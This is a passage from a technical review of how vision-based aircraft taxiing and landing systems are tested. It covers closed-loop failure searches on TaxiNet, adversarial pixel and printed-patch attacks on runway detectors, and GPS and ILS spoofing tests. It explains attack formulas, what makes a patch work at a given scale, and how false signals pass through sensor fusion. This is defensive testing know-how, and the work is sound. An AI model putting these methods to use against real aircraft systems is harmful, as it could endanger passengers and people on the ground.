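At each step, the program receives a reward of log p(a), where p(a) is the assumed probability of that step's disturbance. The reward is less negative for more likely disturbances. If the run ends safely, the program receives a heavy penalty that grows with the distance from failure, so it can measure its progress even from unsuccessful runs. It searches the possible sequences of disturbances as a tree, as a chess program searches moves, and spends more time on branches that have led to higher rewards.

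In 400 undisturbed runs, the network kept the aircraft within about a metre of the centreline after 20 seconds. Julian and colleagues then let the program change the brightness of every pixel in the network's 8-by-16 input image by a limited amount. The program found no failure with changes of up to 2.7% of the brightness range. At 2.8%, it found a sequence of pushes to one side or the other that took the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 one-second steps. At 4%, pushing the same way in every frame was enough, like the constant error in the worked example.

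At a disturbance strength of 3.5%, pushing the aircraft left throughout did not force it off the pavement, but the program found that steering it right and then sharply left did. When the program was given more strengths to search over, it made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centreline until it left the pavement. When Julian and colleagues replaced the calculated disturbances with the best of 5,000 random ones per frame, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres from the centreline.

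Random sampling easily found failures for Fremont and colleagues but not for Julian and colleagues, because failures were much rarer in the space the second group searched. In the first study, nearly half of all combinations of time, cloud and starting position made the original TaxiNet fail. The second study searched patterns of noise across 128 pixels, where random values mostly cancel out and only a few coordinated patterns push the estimate steadily one way.

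The runs also showed that the network was easiest to fool while the aircraft crossed the gap between two painted centreline dashes. To check this, Julian and colleagues replayed the same disturbances from other starting points, and only the runs that crossed between dashes reached the edge. They suggested adding a second camera on the left wing, but did not test this or retrain the network.

The failure that the formula ranks as "most likely" may not be the most likely in practice, because the formula treats the disturbance in each frame as independent. A wet patch or a skid mark stays in view for many frames and pushes the same way each time, so a steady push may be fairly common even though the formula gives it a low probability. The formula also multiplies one probability per step, which favours short sequences. In Julian and colleagues' table, an 11-step failure with disturbances of 4%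 scored as more likely than the 26-step failure at 2.8%.

### Mapping the unsafe starting positions

Chakraborty and colleagues worked backwards from the failure to calculate the set of starting positions and headings from which the steering network eventually takes the aircraft off the runway, more than 10 metres from the centreline. Their method extends *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), which computed such sets on a grid and could handle only a few environmental conditions. The newer method uses a second neural network, which learns the boundary of the unsafe set from about a million simulated images, at three times of day and under clear or overcast skies.

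The calculation took about 15 hours, whereas simulating a full run from each of the million starting points would have taken an estimated 70 days. However, the learned boundary is an approximation and can be wrong near the edge.

By day, from some positions, TaxiNet mistook a stripe at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered towards it. At night the stripe was too dark to detect, and the aircraft taxied correctly from the same positions. From other positions it failed only at night, because it could not detect the real centreline. Stress tests that assume night is always harder than day would miss the daytime failure.

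Clouds made little difference, whereas Fremont and colleagues had found that they mattered a good deal. The two teams tested different versions of the network against different limits, and many deviations that exceed a 1.5-metre limit fall within a 10-metre one.

Chakraborty and colleagues then collected failure images from the unsafe set on one runway, added them to the original training data and retrained the network. The unsafe set shrank by 20%. On a runway that had supplied none of the new images, the retrained network was better from some positions and worse from others, and it still failed where a second runway merges from the side. They had to repeat the failure images many times in the training set before the network learned from them, while keeping enough ordinary images that it didn't lose what it had learned before.

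Camera noise alone can make a taxiing aircraft fail its requirement to stay near the centreline. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox that draws statistical conclusions from random runs, added noise to every pixel of TaxiNet's reduced image and started the aircraft 5 metres off the centreline. After 100 metres of taxiing, the aircraft could not be relied on to be within 1 metre of the line even 90% of the time. The test used 381 simulated samples.

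### A landing system with vision in the loop

Closed-loop searches of landing systems are much rarer. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2021), Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues built a landing system for a simulated Beechcraft Baron, a light twin-engined aircraft, and tested it over the last 800 metres before the runway at Ann Arbor. A neural detector finds the runway, other software locates landmarks by matching the image against stored reference images, and PnP calculates the aircraft's position from them. They took the height from the barometer because the camera's estimate was less reliable.

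Shoouri and colleagues wrote five requirements for the final approach, with limits on forward speed, sideways speed, descent rate, distance from the extended centreline and height relative to the glide path. They checked these against recordings of two real flights, and both flights broke the limit on forward speed. They suspect sensor noise, and say their limits were rough estimates. If real landings break a requirement, a search will find many "failures" that no pilot would worry about, so this check belongs at the start of any such project.

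Their search tool, Breach, first added noise to the true aircraft state, one quantity at a time, to find how much the controller could tolerate:

| Quantity | Largest error with no failure found |
|---|---|
| Sideways position | 6.5 m |
| Distance to the runway | 15% |
| Height | 16% |
| Roll | 2° |
| Heading | 2.5° |
| Pitch | 6° |

The vision system's average sideways error was about 0.3 metres, well within the limit. With vision in the loop and the aircraft starting on the glide path, the search found no violations of the requirements.

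These tolerances are optimistic. Breach tested only five noise sequences for each limit. If a fifth of all sequences at some noise level caused a failure, five random ones would miss it about a third of the time. The table also doesn't cover combined errors, and a camera that misplaces the runway usually gets several quantities wrong at once.

Shoouri and colleagues next started the aircraft away from the glide path, on a grid of deviations up to 10 metres in each direction. With the true position as input, the landing met the requirements from about 6 metres on one side to 7 on the other, and from 9 metres below to 8 above. When the vision system supplied the position, the acceptable region shrank to 4 metres on one side and 6 on the other, and to 7 metres below and 6 above. This was roughly 40% less area, and the region's edges became blurred. In the worst cases the aircraft oscillated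 so much that the runway left the picture and the vision system had nothing to measure. A still-image test cannot find that failure, because it occurs only when the system's steering changes what the camera sees. All the runs were in still air, and they did not retrain the detector.

### Newer closed-loop work

Little of the recent work repeats this kind of search on a full landing. Bansal and Wang (2024), in *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System*, calculated the set of positions that a vertically landing air taxi could reach and checked it against many scenarios in a photorealistic simulator. *FalconWing* (2025) describes ten autonomous landing trials with a real ultra-light aircraft in an indoor arena. The experimenters put powder on the landing gear, measured the touchdown marks, and replayed each attempt in simulation from the same starting state. This allows a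 direct comparison between simulator and reality, but ten trials under indoor lighting cannot reveal rare failures. The simulator in *PASS* can produce realistic images for a whole approach, but it flies prescribed trajectories, so it cannot show what happens when the detector's errors steer the aircraft.

To avoid the computation needed for rendering, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, trained a small network to generate the camera image for any aircraft position and any setting of a few physical conditions, such as lighting, so that each step of a simulated run needs only a quick calculation. On held-out taxiing images, the network was more accurate than an earlier image generator with up to 130 times as many parameters. They ran their full search-and-proof procedure on a car-braking problem, not on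 taxiing. In the car-braking problem, random sampling of starting states and conditions found most of the failing runs.

This kind of search can find only failures that occur on images its image network can generate. If that network had been trained only on images from cloudy days, it would never have generated the aircraft's shadow, and the search would have missed TaxiNet's afternoon failures.

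## Adversarial tests with altered images and printed patterns

The searches over roll, light and cloud looked for failures that could happen by accident. In an adversarial test, a program optimises the input itself to make the model fail, as a hostile person might. EASA uses "adversarial" more broadly, to include images that are merely unusual. The result of an adversarial test depends on how much the tester assumes the attacker knows and can change, so the tester has to decide this first.

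### What the attacker knows, touches and wants

A threat model describes the attacker's knowledge, access and goal. An attacker with "white-box" knowledge knows the network's structure and parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. One with "black-box" knowledge can at most submit images and see the results. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) assumed white-box knowledge for an attack on a car detector, because this assumption shows the most damage an attacker could do and because some detectors use public code. The same assumption is reasonable for runway detectors, since several of those described above are retrained YOLO networks.

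Access matters as much as knowledge:

| What the attacker can touch | How a tester represents it | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels inside the aircraft's computer | Small changes to every pixel | Needs a way into the computer |
| The runway surface or ground nearby | A pattern in the simulated scene, later a printed one | Shallow viewing angle, airport security, changing distance |
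| Another aircraft | A pattern on its skin | Covers few pixels until the aircraft is close |
| The camera lens | A fixed, blurred overlay on every frame | Needs access to the parked aircraft |

A mark on the lens keeps the same size and position in every frame, however far away the runway is. It is also far out of focus, so only coarse blotches of colour reach the sensor.

An attacker might want the system to miss the runway, detect a false one, or misplace the runway's corners. Misplaced corners are usually more dangerous than a missed runway because the resulting guidance is wrong but still appears normal.

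Fooling the network also does not always endanger the vehicle. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) notes that only some printed patterns cause a wrong prediction that leads to unsafe driving. To test the car's safety functions, the experimenters skipped the patterns and fed errors of the size reported in earlier attacks directly into the network's output. A landing team could do the same in a closed-loop simulator to see whether a given corner error would make the landing unsafe before printing any patterns.

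A statement such as "the detector resisted 95% of attacks" can't be interpreted without a threat model. If the attacker in the test could change each pixel by only one brightness level and knew nothing about the network, the figure is almost no guide to how the detector would perform against an attacker who has a copy of the parameters and can reach the runway.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls an attack scenario contrived if the same attacker has an easier or more effective option. It gives the example of a stop sign, where a printed pattern may defeat a car's sign detector, but so would a plastic sheet over the sign. By this test, a subtle pattern on a runway has to be compared with cruder sabotage, which a pilot or an airport inspector is more likely to notice.

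### Small changes to every pixel

The standard digital attack looks for the most harmful change within a fixed limit:

maximise L( f(x + r), y ) subject to |rᵢ| ≤ b for every pixel value i

Here x is the image, f the model, y the correct output and r the change to the image. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse, and b is the most that any pixel value may change. If b is two brightness levels out of 255, a person would see no difference between the original and altered images. The calculation searches for the worst violation of EASA's stability formula near one image.

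Tiny changes to an image can do harm because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose that raising any one pixel value by one level moves the detector's score up or down by a millionth. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million values. An attacker who shifts each value by one level in the harmful direction moves the score by 1.2, while random noise of the same size moves it by only about 0.001 because most of the effects cancel. Real networks are not this simple, but the example shows why Julian and colleagues could push a simulated aircraft off the taxiway with calculated disturbances but not with random ones.

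The result of a pixel attack depends heavily on its strength. In the taxiing study, a slightly stronger disturbance turned a clean result into a failure, so a test at a single limit could have supported either conclusion. A plot of error rate against b is far more informative. The result also depends on the optimisation effort, because a program that takes one step towards higher loss will usually find weaker attacks than one that takes fifty smaller steps. A failed attack therefore does not show that other attacks would fail.

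Unlike adversarial tests, formal proofs cover every change within the limit. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) describes such proofs for an image classifier under development at Airbus. A proof that covers changes of up to four brightness levels also covers changes of up to three, and a harmful change found within a limit of six also falls within a limit of seven. The Airbus and Hebrew University team used this ordering to skip nearly 60% of the calculations.

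The classifier was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. This is unsurprising if the noise could change each pixel separately, since brightness and contrast each alter the whole image through a single number.

### Whether pixel attacks matter in flight

These attacks are arguably a poor guide to the risks in flight. Hartnett and colleagues point out that an adversary inside the defender's network could probably do something far more destructive than adjust pixels. On an aircraft, someone who can rewrite camera frames could perhaps overwrite the calculated position instead. Nobody outside the computer can change a million pixels by chosen amounts, and ordinary camera noise does not line up in the harmful direction. The attack is more plausible if images travel between separate systems, where somebody could alter them on the way.

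Pixel attacks show which parts of an image most affect a model's output, and an engineer can run them in an afternoon without a printer or an aircraft. Fifty steps on each of the 2,212 test images that Dario and colleagues used would take about 110,000 forward and backward passes through the network, a modest job for a small detector. If the strongest effects come from the fields around the runway and not from its edges, the detector relies on features that Cappi and colleagues say should have no influence.

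Both arguments seem right. Pixel attacks are useful for comparing two versions of a detector or finding a suspicious dependence on the background, but their success rate should not be used as a failure rate in a safety case.

### Adversarial training on runway images

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate attack images during training and teach the model to give the right answer on them. Li, Angelov and colleagues tried this on LARD in *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*. They adapted a large network trained on road-lane images, using pairs of runway images, one clean and one attacked. Five simulated organisations each held 2,800 images and shared only their updates to the model, which is known as federated learning.

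They tested the result on 2,221 synthetic images and 103 real ones, using seven attack algorithms:

| Test | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, with adversarial training | 19.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacked images, with adversarial training | 21.4% | 29.0% |
| Attacked images, same method without adversarial training | 43.9% | 48.5% |

Adversarial training halved the error on attacked synthetic images, bringing it close to the error on clean ones. The error percentages are averages over six estimates, including distance and path angles, so they are not comparable with the share of missed runways that Dario and colleagues reported.

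The evidence for robustness is weaker than it appears in the table. Li and colleagues generated the test attacks with the same algorithms as the training attacks and do not state how far each pixel could change. Averaging over seven attacks also hides the worst one. Six attacks with a 20% error and one with 30% would also average 21.4%, and a real attacker would choose the one with 30%. All the attacks were digital, so the study provides no evidence about patterns on the ground.

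### Why a printed pattern has a harder job

A printed pattern, often called an adversarial patch, changes only a small area of the scene but can change that area a great deal. The attacker optimises the pattern on a computer and prints it. The pattern must still affect the network after the printer, sunlight, air and camera have altered its appearance.

The aircraft also keeps moving, so one pattern has to work at many sizes, angles and light levels. Attackers allow for this by optimising the average result over many simulated conditions:

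minimise E[ s( x with t(p) pasted in ) ]

Here p is the pattern, t is a random change such as resizing, rotating or dimming, s is the detector's confidence in the real object, and E is the average over images and changes.

An adversarial pattern designed to work everywhere is much less effective than one fitted to a single image. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured the difference in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, using a network that outlines vehicles seen from above. Separate printable patterns fitted to each of 24 images all succeeded, while a single printable pattern meant for all vehicles and heights succeeded on 42% of the same images. A pattern's success in one photograph is therefore weak evidence that it would defeat a model throughout an approach of several hundred frames.

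Colour is another constraint, though its effect is less predictable. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found the printed colours about 46% less saturated than the requested ones. They optimised patterns that differed only in the permitted colours. The patterns limited to printable colours succeeded more often than the others against one vehicle-outlining network (78% versus 66%) but less often against another (43% versus 55%). A tester therefore cannot assume that a pattern in vivid screen colours represents the worst case.

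### How many pixels a pattern covers

The formula for the runway's width in the image also gives the width of a pattern. With a focal length of 3,000 pixels, a pattern 3 metres wide covers 3,000 × 3 / 1,852, or about 5 pixels, from one nautical mile (1,852 metres) away. From 300 metres away, it covers 30 pixels.

A pattern lying flat on the runway looks much shorter than it is wide, because the aircraft sees it from only about 3 degrees above the ground. Its apparent height shrinks by the sine of that angle, to about 5%. For a 3-metre square at the aiming point and an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second:

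| Distance | Width in image | Height if upright | Height if flat | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,852 m | 4.9 px | 4.9 px | 0.25 px | 26 s |
| 1,000 m | 9 px | 9 px | 0.5 px | 14 s |
| 600 m | 15 px | 15 px | 0.8 px | 9 s |
| 300 m | 30 px | 30 px | 1.6 px | 4 s |

Four seconds before the aircraft reaches it, the flat pattern appears in the camera image as a streak less than two pixels high, too thin to show a design. To fill 30 by 30 pixels from one nautical mile away, the pattern would have to be about 19 metres wide and 350 metres long, and airport staff would almost certainly notice it. If the detector shrinks the camera image before processing it, the pattern has to be even larger.

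Simulations by Shrestha and colleagues give a rough idea of how many pixels a pattern must span to succeed. Their 2-metre pattern succeeded on 69% of near-vertical views from heights of 19 to 30 metres, where it spanned about 47 to 75 pixels. From 40 to 50 metres, where it spanned 28 to 36 pixels, it succeeded on 7%. The models and targets differ from those in a landing system, but a 3-metre upright pattern would span 47 pixels or more only within about 190 metres of the camera.

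### Printed patterns in front of real cameras

Most evidence from physical tests comes from cameras looking down at vehicles, and the results conflict. Du and colleagues put printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of three cars and filmed them from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. On the street below the balcony, the detector's average confidence with a sheet was 20% to 34% of its confidence without one. In the car park below the drone, it was 21%, 51% and 75% for the three cars.

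Some of that drop may come simply from having a sheet on the roof. In the digital version of the car-park test, a random pattern cut confidence by 51% on average. Two of the printed sheets cut it by only 25% and 49%. Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern for comparison. The street results are more convincing, because the printed sheets cut confidence by 66% to 80% there, while a digital random pattern cut it by only 29%.

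Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, studied the same setting and the same type of detector, YOLOv3, with white-box knowledge. They compared a pattern on the car's roof, strips on the ground around three sides of the car, and strips along its two long sides. Each cell below gives the average drop in the detector's confidence, followed by its mAP (0 to 100). Without a pattern, the mAP was 56.2.

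| Placement | Random pattern | Optimised pattern | Optimised with simulated weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 29% / 20.0 | 73% / 6.0 | 54% / 4.1 |
| Around three sides | 21% / 27.3 | 86% / 7.5 | 79% / 4.9 |
| Along two sides | 16% / 39.7 | 67% / 10.9 | 66% / 5.5 |

A random pattern on the roof already lowered the mAP from 56 to 20, so most of the adversarial patterns' effect there came from covering part of the car. Woo and Lee conclude that simulating weather during optimisation does not help the attacker. Their confidence figures support this, but the patterns optimised with simulated weather lowered mAP more than those optimised without it in all three placements.

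The strips around the car did best in the computer tests, while the roof sheet did best in the physical test. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on exact placement relative to the car, whereas a sheet on the roof moves with it. The physical results in this comparison are identical to those Du and colleagues published in 2021, which Woo and Lee cite in their results table. The two papers therefore report a single physical experiment, and only two of its measurements involved the strips.

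Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, got the opposite result. They fixed printed patterns to a Jeep in the California desert, laid others along its route, and filmed from a drone, mostly at 400 feet (122 metres). In digital tests, their larger pattern had reduced one detector's mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size had left it at 0.71. They found no frame in the desert videos in which a printed pattern worked as intended.

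The likely reason is scale. One of their digital patterns was 160 pixels wide in satellite images where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so it represented an object 48 metres across, but they printed it 1.2 metres wide. A pattern pasted digitally into an image lost its effect when they shrank either the pattern or the image to 89.5% of its size. The printed patterns did cause false detections in close-up phone photographs, so printing had not destroyed them. The experiment shows that a mismatch in scale can easily ruin an attack. It is weaker evidence that an attack would fail if designed for the right scale, as Du and colleagues did by optimising on photographs of the same two places from similar heights.

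Shrestha and colleagues also found that the attack did not transfer to printed patterns, but their test was small. They put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without the decal. The attack succeeded in none of the 21 pairs of photographs taken in the intended height range. With 95% confidence, the true success rate is below 13.3%. The rate in simulation was 12.1%, so the printed patterns may have worked as well as the simulated ones. The 21 pairs also came from only seven camera positions, which makes them weaker evidence than 21 independent trials.

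Their most useful contribution for testers is the size-matched control. They repeated every test with an ordinary, unoptimised design of the same size and subtracted its success rate. Against one object detector, the optimised pattern succeeded on 5.3% of the vehicles and the ordinary design on 4.9%, so only 0.4 percentage points could be attributed to the optimisation.

### From car roofs to a landing aircraft

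There appear to be no published printed-pattern tests on runway detectors. The evidence for traffic detection is less clear. *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense* (2026) reports an average success rate of about 79% against YOLOv8 detectors, and over 65% when a pattern made for one YOLOv8 variant was used against another. The tests used an existing image set, MAR20, which shows military aircraft from above. An onboard camera sees other aircraft from the side or head-on, and much smaller. With a 3,000-pixel focal length, a 1-metre marking on a fuselage spans 3 pixels at one kilometre.

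The success rates from the overhead tests should not be applied to a landing camera, which views the runway surface from about 87 degrees off vertical. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, attack success fell from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. They had optimised the pattern for near-vertical views, so an attacker who designed one for a shallow angle might do better, but foreshortening would still leave the pattern with fewer pixels in the image. A 3-metre pattern would also span only a fifteenth of the width of a 45-metre runway, whereas the sheets on the cars covered much of the roof.

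The method does carry over. A runway test needs a pattern optimised for the scale at which the camera will see it, an ordinary design of the same size to serve as a control, and results broken down by distance. Upright surfaces near the runway deserve as much attention as the pavement, because the camera sees them face-on.

Most of the car studies measure how far the detector's confidence falls, but tests of a landing system need a different measure of success. A drop from 0.95 to 0.75 does no harm if the threshold is 0.695, as it was for Dario and colleagues. A pattern that leaves the confidence at 0.95 but moves two corners sideways could steer the aircraft off its path, yet it would count as a failed attack if only confidence were measured. The tester should record the position error at each distance and check whether it is in the same direction from frame to frame.

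Scale models are a cheap intermediate step, because an object covers the same number of pixels when its size and its distance from the camera shrink by the same factor. A 3-centimetre pattern seen from 3 metres can stand in for a 3-metre pattern seen from 300 metres. Shrestha and colleagues used model vehicles in this way, but warn that the method does not reproduce haze, full-size surface finish or the motion of the aircraft.

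### Attacking the defended model afresh

Adversarial training is one defence. Others find and blank out a suspicious patch before the detector sees the image, or compare successive frames for sudden changes. Any of them can look excellent against old attack images, because the attacker made those images without knowing about the defence. If g is a filter that cleans the image, the tester has to optimise against the filter and the detector together:

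maximise L( f( g(x + r) ), y )

Testers call this an adaptive attack. For a landing system, the attack should also cover the network that finds the corners, if a separate network draws the box.

An adaptive attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Shrestha and colleagues attacked two vehicle-outlining networks that share part of their design. Against one of them, the attack's loss rose during optimisation instead of falling, and the resulting pattern succeeded on only 0.5% of vehicles, compared with 0.3% for the ordinary design. After they changed the loss and the way the program chose colours, the success rate rose to 5.9%. The gradient search over roll and contrast had similarly understated a runway detector's weakness.

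Some signs of a broken attack are easy to check. The loss should fall steadily, or rise if the program is maximising it, and optimised changes should do more harm than random ones. Images made against the undefended model should not fool the defended model more often than images made directly against the defended model. As the pixel limit b grows to the full brightness range, the attack should succeed on practically every image, because it could then turn the whole picture grey. The attack is broken if the error is still 20% at that limit.

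Few defences for airborne cameras have been tested this way. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision* (2025) reports that, in the AirSim simulator, a modified YOLO detector reduced the success of adaptive attacks on a vision-based tracking system. Shrestha and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that defences that look for fine, busy texture may miss printable patterns, which lose their fine detail before the camera records them.

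As with the searches, testers need to attack the model again after retraining, with the same effort as before so that the results are comparable. The old attack images are worth keeping because they take minutes to run and show whether a weakness the developers had fixed has come back.

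## Sensor-spoofing tests

A false satellite signal can mislead a landing system even if the neural network makes no mistakes. Spoofing tests therefore mainly cover the receivers, the monitor, and the software that combines their outputs, rather than the network itself.

### How often satellite navigation misleads aircraft

Jamming overpowers satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position, which is usually obvious to the crew. Spoofing imitates the signals and makes the receiver report a false position. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin revised in July, treats spoofing as the greater safety risk because crews may not notice it straight away. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) describes about twenty minutes of probable jamming in November. Seven aircraft bound for Schiphol reported problems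 during that time, and all landed safely using other systems.

The best long-run figures cover lost signals. The airlines' trade association, IATA, reports in its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) that aircraft lost GPS 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 times in 2023, 56.1 times in 2024 and, provisionally, 57.1 times in 2025. The small change from 2024 to 2025 is weak evidence about spoofing, because a spoofed receiver has not lost its signal. IATA is still developing a spoofing measure for the same data.

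Most spoofing figures come from incident reports. IATA (2026) says reported spoofing rose 193% between 2023 and 2025, while reported jamming rose 67%. The RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary of an Aviation Week article, says EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. The summary also quotes a belief that the true number is 50 times higher, which would be about 300,000 a year.

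That multiplier looks less extreme next to counts that don't depend on pilots filing reports. El Mostrador's *La invisible guerra aérea por el control de los GPS* (2026), which draws on BBC reporting, cites the consultancy SkAI Data Services, which counted 59,447 cases in the Baltic region alone in 2025, up from 17,243 in 2024. In the Gulf, 99 flights reported spoofing in February 2026 and 5,381 in March, after war with Iran began. An exposure estimate based on the February figure would have been too low by a factor of 54 a month later.

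CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) cites a resolution in which the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for aviation, recognised the growing risk from such interference. This risk is a large part of the case for vision-based landing, since a camera needs no radio signal to see a runway. The case holds only if the rest of the vision system also works without satellites, and many designs would not.

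### Where a false signal enters the system

Satellite signals are not the only ones that someone can falsify:

| Signal | False information | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Position, speed, time | Runway choice, the monitor, the fused position |
| Instrument landing system (ILS), the radio beams that guide aircraft to a runway | Offset from the centreline or glide path | The fused position, or the reference for checking the camera |
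| Position broadcasts from other aircraft | Aircraft that are absent or elsewhere | The traffic list used to confirm camera detections |
| Light reaching a camera | Glare, false objects | The network's input image |
| Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses | Missing or extra surfaces | Obstacle detection, choice of landing zone |
| Radar, including the radar altimeter | Distance, height | Height checks, the moment to level off |

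Errors in the camera or lidar reach the model directly, so a test of the model can include them. The others bypass the model.

Fusion, the step that combines several sensors into one position, gives limited protection against spoofing. It commonly weights each source by one over the square of its expected error. If the satellite position normally has an error of 2 metres and the camera's estimate an error of 8 metres, the satellite position gets 16 times the camera's weight, or 94% of the total. A false signal that shifts the satellite position by 20 metres shifts the fused position by almost 19 metres. Fusion reduces random errors, but a separate check has to reject false sources.

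In traffic detection, a disagreement between the camera and position broadcasts is hard to interpret. *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems* (Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues, 2019) notes that researchers had already injected non-existent aircraft into these broadcasts. If the camera detects nothing at the broadcast position, that is weak evidence of a fake, because a light aircraft 3 kilometres away covers fewer than seven pixels. Discarding every broadcast that the camera cannot confirm would also remove real traffic.

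A monitor that uses the clock and position to decide whether it is daylight could also accept images taken at night if it receives false satellite time. Spoofing can corrupt test data as well. Chigot and colleagues labelled their real runway photographs from GPS positions, and anyone who did this in a region with spoofing could misplace the labels and blame the detector for the mismatch.

On small drones, a false image can also deceive the operator. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes drones that choose the wrong landing zone while the operator, watching a manipulated video feed, notices nothing.

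### Test arrangements, from recorded data to open air

Testers can begin with a log file and move towards real radio signals, at growing cost and with fewer repetitions:

| Arrangement | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Altered recordings | Whether the monitor and cross-checks react, over thousands of runs | Any response by the aircraft |
| Simulation | How the false signal changes the flight path | How a real receiver behaves |
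| Real hardware, connected by cable or inside a shielded room | Whether the receiver accepts the signal, what it reports and how it recovers | The airframe, the antennas and the surroundings |
| Authorised test range | The whole aircraft in real reception conditions | Rare conditions, because flights are few |

The tester alters a recording by adding an error to the logged position, then runs the software on it again. The other logged quantities have to be kept consistent with the new position. If the position slides sideways at 5 metres per second while the logged satellite-derived speed stays unchanged, the system can detect the mismatch with a simple comparison. It will then appear to have detected spoofing when it has only caught a mistake in the test.

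Simulator tests can be closed-loop and include the crew. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) examines the decisions of student pilots in three simulated spoofing scenarios. Such tests matter when the safety assessment relies on a pilot to notice that the indicated position is wrong.

Hardware tests reveal behaviour that a simulated receiver may not reproduce, such as slow recovery. IATA examined about 370,000 flights and found that receivers often needed more than 30 minutes to recover after interference. A simulation in which the true position returns as soon as the interference ends would not show this delay. EASA also warns that a misleading position can appear after the aircraft has left the affected area, for instance on approach.

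Cables and shielded rooms keep the test signal from reaching other receivers, which is both a precaution and a legal requirement. Sathaye and colleagues note that transmitting ILS signals over the air in a public space is illegal, and they used only wired connections and controlled wireless settings. An open-air test needs permission from the spectrum and airspace authorities. EASA encourages civil and military bodies to coordinate before anyone tests or uses equipment that disturbs satellite navigation, and refers them to guidelines from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. A small developer will probably never get time on a range, so the test in the last row of the table may require joining a government-organised trial.

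### False landing beacons and a simulated autoland

Sathaye and colleagues' study remains a useful model of a closed-loop spoofing test, although it targeted an ILS receiver rather than a camera or perception network. The receiver feeds an autopilot that can land the aircraft without a pilot. Sathaye's team linked aviation-grade receiving equipment to the X-Plane flight simulator and let its autoland function fly to a mid-sized US airport. They made five landings at each setting and measured where the aircraft touched down.

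| False course error | Distance from centreline at touchdown |
|---|---|
| 0.5° | about 18 m |
| 1.0° | about 35 m |
| 1.5° | about 52 m |

The edge of a 45-metre runway is 22.5 metres from the centreline. If an aircraft is 18 metres off the centreline and its outer wheels are 3.5 metres from its own centreline, one wheel is 21.5 metres out, past the earlier 21-metre limit for automatic landings. The two larger errors put the aircraft off the runway.

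The distances follow from simple geometry. The antenna that defines the course stands beyond the far end of the runway, and the offset at touchdown is roughly the distance to that antenna multiplied by the tangent of the error:

2,000 m × tan(1°) ≈ 35 m

The autopilot therefore passed on practically the whole error, as the taxiing controller did with a constant 2-metre error in the earlier example.

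The vertical result is harder to predict. A glide path only a tenth of a degree from the correct 3 degrees made the aircraft land almost 800 metres beyond the safe touchdown zone. Three kilometres out, a tenth of a degree is about 5 metres of height, which corresponds to about 100 metres along the runway. The other 700 metres presumably came from the simulated autopilot's behaviour near the ground. A calculation based only on the size of the signal error would have greatly underestimated the overshoot, which is a strong argument for closed-loop tests.

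Sathaye and colleagues saw no abrupt changes in the readings during these landings, so a check that looks only for jumps would have found nothing. They acknowledge that they used no real aircraft and had not yet measured how airline pilots would react. Five landings per setting are enough to show a repeatable offset, but not how often the autoland would recover in unusual conditions.

A camera could have exposed the false course. With the half-degree error, the aircraft is still about 28 metres from the true centreline when it descends through a height of 60 metres, where a crew on the least demanding type of ILS approach must see the runway or break off. At that point it is roughly 1,150 metres from touchdown, and a camera with a focal length of 3,000 pixels would show the offset as about 73 pixels, which even a mediocre runway detector would pick up.

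A camera is least useful in low visibility, when the crew depends most on the ILS. On the most demanding approaches, the crew may descend to 15 metres, about 290 metres from touchdown, before deciding whether to land. In 200-metre visibility, markings at that distance keep about 1% of their contrast. A cross-check between camera and ILS would therefore work well in clear air but hardly at all in dense fog, so a tester should report the two cases separately.

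### Drones with deceived cameras

Most published tests of deceived cameras in flight use small drones. *DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021) targeted stereo cameras, which estimate distance from how far an object shifts between the left and right images. Projected light made the software match the wrong features and report obstacles that did not exist, at apparent distances of 0.5 to 16 metres. The attack worked from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day. It made a commercial drone in flight stop suddenly or drift away, even though the drone combined several sensors.

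An airliner on approach covers 15 metres in about a fifth of a second, so these distances hardly matter for it. They matter more for a delivery drone or air taxi descending slowly onto a landing pad near the public.

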